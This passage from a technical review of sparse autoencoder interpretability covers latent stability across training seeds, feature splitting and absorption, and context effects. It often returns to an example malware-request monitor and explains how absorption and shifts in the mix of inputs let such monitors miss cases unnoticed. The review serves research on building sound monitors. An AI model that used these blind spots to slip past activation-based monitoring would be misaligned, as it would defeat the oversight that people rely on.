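Latents reappeared in about 75% of runs on average, but the distribution had two peaks, a high one near 100% and a smaller one near 0%. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. In this configuration, 52% were stable and 10% unstable. Given the overall average, the remaining 38% must have reappeared in roughly 60% of runs on average, so whether one of them appears in a given run depends partly on chance.

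A few retrainings can't reliably measure how likely a latent is to reappear. A latent with a 60% chance of reappearing in each new run has a 36% chance of appearing in every run if there are two, and a 22% chance if there are three.

To test whether unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues set groups of latents to zero and fed the reconstruction back into GPT-2. Unstable latents fire on 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the unstable latents still changed the reconstruction and the next-token predictions only slightly, while removing the stable ones did much more damage. This is reassuring for someone who wants to explain a model's typical behaviour. It is less reassuring for the owner of the malware monitor, because the test averages over ordinary web text. A latent for a rare and dangerous request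 would contribute almost nothing to that average, even if it were essential when the request came.

Unstable latents tend to respond to spelling, such as words starting with "Tor" or "wr". Stable ones more often respond to grammatical constructions or topics, such as reflexive pronouns or words for peace and calm. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones. OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 latents into stable and unstable from their descriptions alone.

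### Reproducible subspaces

Unstable latents don't reappear individually when the dictionary is retrained, but they occupy much the same region each time. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main dimensions spanned by one run's unstable latents and found that they accounted for another run's unstable latents nearly as well as that run's own main dimensions did. Measured by effective rank, unstable latents occupied 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for stable latents. Even 59% is more than 450 dimensions, so knowing the region narrows down an individual latent very little.

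Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen by creating 100 artificial features in a 32-dimensional space. Eighty had directions of their own, and the other 20 all lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 reappeared only about 25% of the time. Two numbers are enough to describe any sum of vectors in a plane, so many sets of directions in it work about equally well, and which one the SAE learns depends on the seed. This is Gupte and colleagues' rotation argument, with the rotation coming from a change of seed. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this argument explains every unstable latent in a real model.

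Where it does apply, retraining the dictionary loses the latent but keeps the information, so a probe on the whole subspace could still find the concept in a new dictionary.

### Neighbour crowding

Training 96 SAEs to learn which latents are stable takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried to predict stability from a single run. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on the middle of Pythia 70M, using three seeds and three values of k, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256.

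Dead latents, which never fire, explain part of the collapse. They made up 69% of the dictionary at k = 256, but only about 16% of the latents that did fire were stable. Another likely reason is that activations in Pythia 70M have only 512 dimensions. The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues requires every set of 2K directions to be far from linearly dependent. At K = 256, each set would have 512 directions, the most that can be linearly independent in that space.

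Lim and colleagues predicted whether a latent was stable from six statistics, including how often it fires, how strongly, and how much it contributes to the reconstruction. They report the AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen stable latent above a randomly chosen unstable one, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.869 with all six statistics at k = 64, and 0.610 with firing frequency alone. The best single predictor, at 0.816, was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. They left out latents with a match in only one of the other two runs, which made the classifier's task easier than that of a dictionary's owner, who has to judge those latents too.

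Latents in crowded regions were more stable than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected isolated directions to recur in every seed and crowded regions to leave room for rotation. Because any nearby direction in a crowded region might pass the threshold of 0.7, they also compared when the matched latents fire. The activations of a stable latent and its match had a median correlation of 0.90, while those of the latent and its second-best match had a correlation of at most 0.03. The matches were therefore specific, especially in crowded regions.

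The classifier worked almost as well on larger Pythia models. On GPT-2, it scored 0.772 after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to that model. Without rescaling, it scored 0.414, which is worse than guessing. An owner could use such a classifier to choose which latents to monitor, provided someone has already trained dictionaries with several seeds on a similar model.

### More training data

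Longer training makes dictionaries more alike, up to a point. Gerasimov and colleagues varied the training set from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%.

Ghosh and colleagues' count of strict matches to their 500-million-token dictionary leaves out a lot of partial agreement. At 5 million tokens, only 2% of the Gemma-2-2B latents had a strict match, but matching by encoder and by decoder already gave the same counterpart for 67%, and the average cosine between matched decoder directions was 0.45. By 50 million tokens, 83% had such a counterpart. Latents seem to reach roughly the right direction early and then converge on it slowly.

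It is hard to say how much of the remaining gap is due to data, because the comparison lacks a second 500-million-token run with another seed. Such a run wouldn't match the first perfectly either. The figures may also overstate the match between dictionaries, because both runs may have started from the same random weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the latent has the same index number in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely if the runs had started from different weights.

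### Latents that persist across sizes and datasets

Peng and colleagues tested the two predictions of their recovery theorem, one about larger dictionaries and the other about different training texts. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, and trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on embeddings of about 90 million texts.

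Peng and colleagues counted a latent in a smaller dictionary as persistent if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. In dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% were persistent for the Gemini model and 69% for Nemotron. When they matched latents by the correlation of their activations instead, the figures were 60% and 66%. As the theorem predicts, frequently active latents were more likely to persist, though this relationship was weaker in the smallest dictionaries.

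For the second prediction, they trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one from everything else. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of collections. As a baseline, they used principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions of greatest variance. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. Similarity between the collections can't by itself explain the dictionaries' agreement, because principal components from the same collections rarely matched.

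### Why the results seem to clash

Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAEs diverge as they get larger, and Peng and colleagues that larger SAEs recover more and more of one fixed list. Their numbers are closer than their conclusions. Peng and colleagues also retrained some of their Gemini dictionaries with a new seed, and the results fit in with those for language models:

| Latents in the dictionary | Model | Share matched in another run | Matching rule | Source |
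|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Gemini embeddings | 87% | Decoder | Peng and colleagues |
| 16,384 | GPT-2 | 75% on average | Decoder | Gerasimov and colleagues |
| 32,768 | Gemini embeddings | 54% | Decoder | Peng and colleagues |
| 32,768 | Pythia 160M | 42% | Encoder and decoder | Paulo and Belrose |
| 131,072 | Llama 3 8B | 30% | Encoder and decoder | Paulo and Belrose |

The models differ, so the trend can't be attributed to dictionary size alone, but the figure of about 70% clearly comes from a small dictionary. At 32,768 latents, only 48% of the Gemini latents and 39% of the Nemotron latents persisted. The number of persistent latents still grew, from 2,974 to 15,881 for Gemini, although the larger dictionary had only two bigger ones to match. The number of reproducible latents can grow while their share falls, and each side emphasizes one of these changes.

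The seed tests also show that little of the loss is due to dictionary size. At 32,768 latents, 54% of the Gemini latents survived a change of seed and 48% survived the move to both larger dictionaries. Similarly, the change of text accounts for only part of the mismatch across datasets, because at 16,384 latents a new seed on identical text would probably leave at least a quarter of the latents unmatched.

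Leask and colleagues looked for latents of the larger dictionary that are missing from the smaller one. Some must be missing, since the larger dictionary has more latents. Peng and colleagues instead looked for latents of the smaller dictionary that are missing from the larger one.

Raising k in a TopK SAE makes it less sparse and its dictionary less reproducible. On GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable share fell from 62% at k = 32 to 50% at k = 80. Peng and colleagues used k = 32 for their small dictionaries, which is about 1% of the embedding's dimensions. By comparison, k = 64 is 8% of GPT-2's dimensions and 12.5% of Pythia 70M's. When Peng and colleagues raised k to 128 in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary, persistence fell from 73% to 59%.

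The criteria for a match and the choice of which latents to count affect the results more than the matching algorithm does. Gerasimov and colleagues got nearly the same set of matches whether they took each latent's nearest neighbour or forced a one-to-one pairing. Requiring similar activations, however, lowered the Gemini dictionary's match rate by 13 percentage points. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions barely align, while Peng and colleagues include even inactive latents in the denominator.

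The remaining difference is the kind of model. An embedding mainly represents what a whole text is about. Latents for word beginnings and fragments, which make up much of the unstable group in GPT-2, may be less useful for that purpose. If so, embeddings would give more stable dictionaries than token activations do, and the stability Peng and colleagues found would be higher than a monitor that reads a chat model token by token could expect. They describe the activations inside language models as the natural next test.

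### Pooled and identifiable dictionaries

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the latents they share. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 with the highest reappearance probabilities. After brief tuning on about 2 million tokens, it explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Scores improved slightly for probing with a single latent (from 0.656 to 0.673) and for the accuracy of verbal descriptions (from 0.818 to 0.850), but fell slightly on two tests that remove a concept by ablating latents. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents reconstructed worse than one trained from random weights for the same short time.

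During tuning, some of the selected latents moved to directions that reappear less often. Some unstable directions evidently lower the reconstruction loss, so a pooled dictionary would need another stability check after any further training. Changing the type of SAE or reweighting the loss also reduced instability on GPT-2, but these methods usually made reconstruction worse, which pooling avoided.

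*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* makes three changes to the SAE itself. The first lets coefficients be negative, so that one latent can represent both a direction and its opposite. The second adds a penalty to push latents that may fire together towards perpendicular directions. The third replaces the one-step encoder with one that refines its coefficients over five steps. To measure success, the paper matches the dictionaries from two runs and computes the overlap between the sets of latents they activate on the same input. On artificial data with independently drawn directions, the overlap rose from 0.11 for a TopK SAE to 0.997 with all three changes.

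On real activations the gains were smaller and less consistent:

| SAE | Overlap, Pythia 160M | Overlap, DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative coefficients allowed | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Plus the penalty | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Plus the five-step encoder | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The full version was nearly perfect on artificial data. On both models, it reconstructed activations best but was less stable than the unmodified SAE. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* attributes this to training, which doesn't reliably reach the same solution even though the encoder is powerful enough.

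The TopK result for Pythia shows that two dictionaries can have similar directions and still activate different latents. Their directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but the overlap between their active latents was 0.40, which means that the two runs had only about 23 of their 40 active latents per token in common. Overlap is the relevant measure for a monitor because an alarm depends on which latents fire. The paper also proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well while activating different latents, even if the directions are exactly the same.

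### What agreement between seeds doesn't prove

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues each used the same data in the same order for every seed. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but anyone who refits a dictionary will probably also change the data or its order. Lim and colleagues think the shared order makes their runs easier to match, so rates of agreement may be lower in practice.

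Different runs can also learn the same mistake. On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients were the most reproducible type, with 81% of latents stable at about 62 active latents per token, compared with 52% for TopK at 64. But by Dorrell's argument, this penalty rewards merging "dog" and "labrador" into one latent. If merging is optimal, every seed should produce the merged latent. The crowded latents that Lim and colleagues found so stable could be another case. Peng and colleagues interpret clusters of similar directions as mixtures that share a component, which a dictionary with more latents or a higher k would separate. In their Gemini dictionaries, the directions for words beginning with "a" and for its two-letter prefixes had a median cosine of 0.14 at 32,768 latents and 0.01 at 131,072. If that interpretation is right, the stable crowded latents would be the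 same mixtures, formed in several seeds.

Lim and colleagues point out that two latents firing together also doesn't establish that they have the same effect on the model's output. They didn't intervene on the model, and Li's ablations of matched pairs in image models often didn't carry over.

A perfectly stable latent can also match the concept in its label poorly. Refunds and complaints always occurred together in the bank's training chats, so the latent that merges them would reappear with every new seed. Testing that latent on a few labelled chats in which customers politely ask for refunds would reveal the error, which retraining on the original chats can't do.

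## Feature splitting and absorption measured against known labels

To test a latent against labels, researchers need a concept whose correct label is known for every input. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used a word's first letter. This label is unambiguous, and language models can usually name the letter even though they process a common word as a single token.

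### The first-letter task

Chanin and colleagues showed Gemma-2-2B a few words, such as "tartan" and "mirth", with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word, such as "dog". They ran the activation at the "dog" token through Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the words and tested it on the other 20%. The probe shows whether the activation contains the letter. If it does but the latent for that letter does not activate, the SAE has missed information that the model represents.

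For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe and scored it as a classifier. Precision is the share of a latent's firings that are correct, and recall is the share of the concept's cases on which it fires. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. No SAE's latents classified letters as well as the probes did. SAEs with a low L0, meaning few active latents per token, tended to have letter latents with high precision and low recall, and the reverse was true at high L0. On average, F1 peaked at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z it was the lowest tested.

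Feature splitting accounts for some of the missed words. One dictionary has separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and words starting with a capital "L". Each misses many L words, but together they miss few. To detect such splits, Chanin and colleagues used k-sparse probing, in which a classifier may use only k latents. (This k is unrelated to the k of a TopK SAE.) They raised k one step at a time and counted the extra latent as part of a split if it increased F1 by more than 0.03. For L, the second latent added about 0.08 and each later one less than 0.01. Splits were more common in sparser dictionaries.

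Feature absorption is harder to notice. In a layer 3 dictionary, latent 6510 looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It does not fire on "short", although the probe classifies that word correctly and the model can spell it. Latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word. Its decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Ablating latent 1085 made the model much less confident of the letter S, and no other latent had a comparable effect. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from latent 1085, ablating the latent had little effect.

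They turned this case into a measure:

absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

A word counts as absorbed if the probe classifies it correctly while all the main latents for its letter are silent, including any splits found by k-sparse probing. One latent must also have by far the largest ablation effect, and its direction must have a cosine above 0.025 with the probe. These conditions exclude words where several latents share the missing direction or the main latent still fires weakly, so Chanin and colleagues consider the rate an underestimate. The measure also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating a latent at the word has little effect.

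Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including ones trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs and varied widely between letters, but showed no clear pattern by layer. Switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on another letter's changed the model's answer completely for some words and not at all for others.

### Why the loss rewards absorption

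Suppose "starts with L" and "lion" have perpendicular directions a and b, each of length 1, and the activation for "lion" is a + b. As with "dog" and "labrador", using two separate latents gives a summed activation of 2, while using one merged latent gives 1.41. Merging also reduces the number of active latents (L0) from two to one.

To make this saving, the "starts with L" latent must stop firing on "lion" while still firing on "lamp". Chanin and colleagues show how an SAE can get there gradually. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The encoder of the general latent reads a − δb instead of a, so it fires at strength 1 − δ on "lion" and at full strength on other L words. The lion latent makes up the difference by tilting its decoder direction from b towards b + δa. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ. If decoder directions have length 1, as they usually do, the summed activation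 on "lion" is

(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41. Training can therefore slide into absorption in small steps, each of which lowers the loss.

The decoder direction of the "starts with L" latent remains exactly a throughout this process. If one training run produced the latent with the gap and another produced it without the gap, their decoder directions would have a cosine similarity of 1. Most of the retraining experiments matched latents by decoder direction, so they would have counted this pair as the same feature.

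Chanin and colleagues confirmed the mechanism by training small SAEs on artificial features. When four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with another, the more general latent developed the predicted gap. Less tidy data led to partial absorption. When the general feature varied slightly in strength, its latent typically fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 if the specific feature was present, and did not fire at all if the general feature was weaker than usual. When the specific feature occurred without the general one in 5% of its occurrences, the general latent dropped only to 0.67. An alarm with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore detect the general feature at 0.67 but not at 0.22.

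A BatchTopK SAE also showed absorption, although merging features doesn't help it when the active latents fit within its limit. In this experiment, the artificial inputs contained 2.14 active features on average but the SAE could use only 2 latents, so merging two features freed a latent for a third.

### Recall when the inputs change

Absorption leaves a gap in a fixed part of a concept, so a latent's overall recall depends on how often inputs fall into that part. If the concept's cases come in several kinds, then

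recall = s₁r₁ + s₂r₂ + …

where each s is one kind's share of the cases and each r is the latent's recall on that kind.

Suppose the malware latent fires on every request for malware except requests for ransomware, which a more specific latent has absorbed. In the month of chats that the owner checked, ransomware made up 20% of malware requests, so recall was 80%. A year later it makes up 60%, so recall is 40%, even though the model and the dictionary haven't changed. With 100 malware requests in each month, alarms fall from 80 to 40, and malware requests appear to have halved. The reconstruction error doesn't reveal the missed requests either, because the absorbing latent reconstructs them well.

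Peng and colleagues measured a real case in their dictionaries for Gemini embeddings. They looked for the latent that best detects words beginning with "a" and broke down its recall by the first two letters:

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ah" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

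For the dictionary with 2,048 latents, recall would be about 85% on a test set of 80% "ah" words and 20% "ab" words, and about 39% if the shares were reversed. Recall would hardly change for the smallest and largest dictionaries.

An owner who knows about the gap can add the absorbing latent to the alarm. Another option is to sum all latents' contributions along the concept's direction. This would have caught "short", because latent 1085 contributed roughly the amount that latent 6510 left out. But finding that direction requires labelled examples, and the owner could use those to train a linear probe on the activations instead. In the first-letter task, such a probe did better than the letter latents of every SAE.

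### Parent features that return

The table also shows a general latent, or parent, disappearing in a medium-sized dictionary and returning in a large one, as Peng and colleagues' theory predicts.

They explain the dip with a small example about pets. A dictionary with one latent learns a direction that is mostly "pet", with a little "dog" and "cat" mixed in, and this latent fires on every pet. With two latents, the best choice is one for pet plus dog and one for pet plus cat, so neither fires on every pet. With three, the dictionary can represent "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. The Gemini dictionary with 2,048 latents seems to be at the middle stage. Its "ab" latent points mostly along the "ab" direction of the largest dictionary but also contains 0.36 of the "a" direction, and the latents for "ap" and "as" are similar mixtures. This comparison can't show that the largest dictionary is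 free of such mixtures, because its directions served as the reference, but the recall figures don't depend on that choice.

To test the prediction more widely, Peng and colleagues used three labelled hierarchies: word prefixes, cities grouped by region, and biological species. For each label, they chose the best latent and threshold on one part of the data and measured F1 on the rest. Average F1 was highest with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies, from general to specific.

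The number of active latents, k, also rose with dictionary size, from 32 in SAEs with up to 4,096 latents to 64 in those with up to 32,768 and 128 in the two largest. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller dictionaries the same k as the largest, the dip for "a" disappeared. They conclude that too tight a limit on active latents may be the main cause of splitting. The return of parents in large dictionaries may therefore be due more to the higher k than to size. Training dictionaries of every size with k fixed at 32 would show whether size alone brings the parents back.

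In Gemma-2-2B, however, Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at 65,000 latents than at 16,000. Peng and colleagues could reply that 65,000 is still a middle size for a language model's token activations. Their theory doesn't specify the size at which a given parent should return, so the parent's absence at any one size can't refute it. Raising the number of active latents on Gemma increased the letter latents' recall but reduced their precision.

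### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the loss instead. They train one dictionary but require its first latents to rebuild the activation without help from the rest. With x̂ₘ as the reconstruction from the first m latents, the main part of the loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

For Gemma-2-2B, the sum covered sizes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and the full 65,536. Each latent has the same coefficient in every reconstruction that includes it.

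Suppose the "starts with L" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "lion" latent comes later. If the "starts with L" latent doesn't fire on the word "lion", the smallest reconstruction has no active latent for the word, and its squared error is 2. If it does fire, the error is 1. Absorption still means one fewer active latent in the full dictionary, but it now makes the smaller reconstructions worse.

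Bussmann and colleagues first observed the problem in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In a dictionary with 1,000 latents, the female-word latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka dictionary with 25,000 latents had specific latents for Lily and Sue as well as a general female-word latent with no such gaps.

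On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka and BatchTopK SAEs with about 40 active latents per token:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption on first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Training took about 50% longer. The absorption scores come from a suite of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, who replaced the ablation step with a direct calculation. If latent i fires with coefficient fᵢ and decoder direction dᵢ, its share of the probe's signal is

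fᵢ(dᵢ · p) / (x · p)

where p is the probe direction and x the activation. This version works at every layer, allows several latents to share in the absorption, and detects main latents that fire too weakly. Its scores therefore aren't comparable with the original absorption rate. Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, and Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores.

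The nested loss discourages a specific latent from absorbing a general one only if the general one is in an earlier group. First letters are common enough for their latents to be in early groups. Requests for malware are rare, so the malware and ransomware latents that a monitor needs could both end up in the last group of almost 35,000 latents, where the loss is the same as an ordinary SAE's. Nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same features recur across training runs or sparsity levels, according to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

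### Co-occurrence in the training data

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) treats merged latents as the best response to the training data. It compares dictionaries by the number of active latents (the rate), the reconstruction error (the distortion) and how much each latent mixes concepts (its polysemanticity). An SAE generally can't improve one of these without worsening another. The two percentage points of explained variance that Matryoshka SAEs lose seem to be an example of this tradeoff.

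They work out one case with three concepts and room for two latents, which applies to the bank's chats as follows. Let the concepts be refunds, complaints and lost cards. One dictionary has a latent for refunds and one for lost cards. The other has a latent for refunds and one for refunds combined with complaints, and nothing for lost cards. If up to two latents can fire at once, the second dictionary has the smaller error when

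P(refund and complaint only) > P(lost card, with at most one of the others)

If 10% of the training chats are refund complaints without a lost card and 6% are counted on the right-hand side, the second dictionary is better. If the bank's customers later lose their cards more often, these figures may become 3% and 12%. The first dictionary would then be better, but the frozen dictionary still has no latent for lost cards. The condition depends on how often concepts occur together, not on their correlation, and Mencattini and colleagues give an example in which merging is optimal even though the correlation is zero.

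These derivations assume that directions are perpendicular and that latents always add whole concepts, and the example uses a dictionary with fewer latents than concepts. Under these conditions, Mencattini and colleagues conclude that an SAE can avoid mixing without a higher rate or distortion only if its training data changes. For someone fitting a monitor, that would mean including many malware requests that are about ransomware and many that aren't.

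A general latent can also replace specific ones, which has the opposite effect on a monitor. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too. In their model, k related concepts are active at once. They share a common direction, and each adds a direction of its own with strength α. With a penalty of λ per active latent, k separate latents cost λk and leave no error, while the shared latent alone costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. The shared latent is cheaper when

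λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

For α = 0.5, that means a penalty of at least 0.5 for two active concepts and 0.33 for four. In this regime, an alarm for the whole family would still work, but an alarm for one member would have no latent to rely on. The formula predicts which families should tend most strongly towards a shared direction. In dictionaries for Pythia 160M, the ranking of word families from WordNet, a lexical database, matched the prediction with correlations of magnitude 0.61 and 0.91 at the two layers tested on new families.

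Mencattini and colleagues also checked whether SAEBench scores measure mixing in general. If one SAE has both fewer active latents and a smaller error than another, a faithful score should usually show more mixing in the first. On TopK SAEs for Gemma, the absorption score ordered such pairs about as well as chance, and on ReLU SAEs it tended to reverse them. This is only a weak objection to using the score for its original purpose. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) left absorption out of an audit of SAEBench because it diagnoses one specific failure. A low score means that the latents for first letters have few gaps, but it doesn't show that the dictionary's other latents each stand for one concept.

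### Absorption in other contexts and later checkpoints

No one seems to have directly measured whether the same words stay absorbed when they appear later in a text or after further training. In the closest work, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) applies the SAEBench score to SAEs on compressed models, and *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) applies it to models with some of their weights removed. But a score for a whole dictionary can stay the same while the absorbed words change, for example if the S latent starts firing on "short" and stops firing on "snake".

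The first-letter task would make a direct test fairly easy. Researchers could place the same words after 10 tokens of text and after 10,000, or run them through successive checkpoints with one frozen dictionary, and list the words that fail to activate the main latent each time. They would need to refit the probe for every condition, because a change in the model's own direction for the letter could otherwise be mistaken for absorption.

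Partial absorption gives some reason to expect that the words a latent misses will change with context and training. In the artificial data, a modest drop in the strength of the general feature was enough to stop its latent from firing. If a longer context or further training slightly weakens a concept's signal, the latent could stop firing on words where it barely fired before. This is a guess from a model with four features, and nobody has yet tested it on a language model.

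### Concepts without clean labels

First letters are an unusually convenient concept to test because every word has exactly one, the label follows from the spelling, and the model can state the answer. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that researchers can directly check the match between concepts and latents only where they know the true relations, as in synthetic data. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts in a language model, let alone labels for them. People even disagree about what counts as malware. If a malware latent does not activate on a request for a script that tests passwords, it may have missed a case, or the person who labelled the request as malware may have been too strict.

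Spelling tests may also exaggerate absorption. Dictionaries have many latents for single words, so many latents for words starting with S could absorb the general "starts with S" feature. A concept such as deception has no comparable list of fixed instances. The stories about Lily and the recall figures for word prefixes show that absorption isn't confined to one model or one kind of text, but they don't measure how often it affects abstract concepts. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a step toward measuring this by extending the first-letter test to families of concepts in GPT-2.

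The owner of the malware monitor can still use the method without labelling everything. A few hundred test requests, sorted into ransomware, password stealers, phishing kits and other kinds, would be enough to measure recall on each kind. Average recall depends on the mix of requests, which the owner can't control. The lowest figure is the recall the monitor would have if everyone switched to the kind it detects worst.

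## Features along a single text as its context grows

The owner's test requests were short, but many real requests arrive late in a long chat. Even if the model and the dictionary are both frozen, a long context can cause two separate problems. First, the dictionary may fit worse, so that it reconstructs less of each late activation or needs more latents to reconstruct it equally well, while the malware latent still fires almost only on requests for malware. Second, the latent's meaning may change even though the reconstruction is as good as before. For example, the latent may also fire on harmless messages in any chat that mentioned malware 5,000 tokens earlier.

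Published measurements mostly concern the fit, or the activations themselves. There is much less evidence on whether meanings change.

### Activations at different positions

Lubana and colleagues compared positions within texts from the Pile, a large English corpus, using Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To estimate the intrinsic dimension at a position, they took the activations there from many texts, scaled each to length one, and computed

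d = 1 / (average squared cosine between activations from two different texts)

The dimension d equals k when the activations spread evenly over k perpendicular directions, and it rose steadily with position. As a control, shuffling the positions within each text keeps every activation but removes the order. In this "stationary surrogate" the dimension stayed nearly constant, so the rise does depend on position.

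They conclude that later activations contain more concepts, but the measure can't establish this because it compares texts with each other. Suppose every activation contains exactly one concept, drawn from 10 equally common ones early in a text and from 100 later on. The chance that two texts share a concept then falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100, so d rises from 10 to 100, even though each activation still needs only one latent. Texts that start alike and then diverge would produce a similar rise. The derivation also assumes a fixed list of nearly perpendicular directions, with only the coefficients changing, so a higher d is not evidence that the directions have moved.

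Their second measurement is autocorrelation, the cosine between a token's activation and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier in the same text. The autocorrelation varied with position. For this measurement, the surrogate replaces each value with the average for that distance between tokens, so it cannot vary with position and can serve only as a visual reference.

The third measurement is the share of an activation's variance that lies in the space spanned by the activations before it. With 500 previous tokens, the share was as high as 80%. For comparison, 500 random directions would cover about 22% of Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions. The calculation uses the current activation to find the best mixture of earlier ones, so the 80% measures overlap with the context, not how well the activation could have been predicted in advance.

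*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that on reasoning tasks with longer inputs, the model's final-layer activations became sparser, while those in the middle layers stayed fairly stable. This is compatible with the earlier result, though it looks like the opposite trend, because sparsity describes how concentrated a single activation is, while the earlier result describes how much activations differ between texts. Neither result involves a dictionary, so neither can show that a latent fits worse or has changed its meaning.

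### Temporal Feature Analysis

Lubana and colleagues' method for splitting an activation into a predictable part and a remainder is called Temporal Feature Analysis. It works in four steps:

1. An encoder turns the current activation and all earlier ones into coefficients.
2. An attention layer uses the current token's coefficients to choose weights for the earlier tokens, then averages the earlier coefficients with those weights.
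3. The decoder turns this average into a vector, the predictable part, and the method subtracts it from the activation.
4. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK SAE encodes the remainder, the new part, with a few latents.

The reconstruction is the sum of the two parts, and only the new part has to be sparse. Calling the other part "predictable" is a slight overstatement, because the second step already uses the current activation.

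On web text, the method reconstructed Gemma-2-2B's activations as well as a BatchTopK SAE did. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance, while the new part explained 66%. Much of the predictable part therefore seems to hardly vary.

Lubana and colleagues tested what each part represents on several kinds of text. For one test, they had GPT-5 write 50 stories with clear breaks between events, such as a sudden change of scene. In the predictable part, tokens had similar coefficients only when they came from the same event. Ordinary SAEs showed low similarity both within and across events, and tended to group tokens by word, such as one "and" with another, regardless of where they occurred.

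Garden-path sentences mislead the reader at first. In "The old man the boat", "man" is the verb, but most people initially read "the old man" as a person. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the words by their SAE coefficients, the groups matched the misleading reading, while clustering by the predictable part gave the correct one. They also compared 50 such sentences with unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". The similarities among subject, verb and object differed a lot between the two versions for SAEs, but hardly at all for the predictable part. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model processes text from left to right, so its activation at "man" can't depend on "the boat". A method that averages over earlier tokens also tends to make neighbouring phrases similar whatever the sentence means.

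The dialogue test used the first 350 tokens of 1,000 chats. On a two-dimensional map of the coefficients, the predictable part separated the user's tokens from the assistant's and followed a smooth path through each conversation. The SAE coefficients jumped back and forth, scoring 25 to 30 on a measure of how winding the path is, compared with about 2 for the predictable part.

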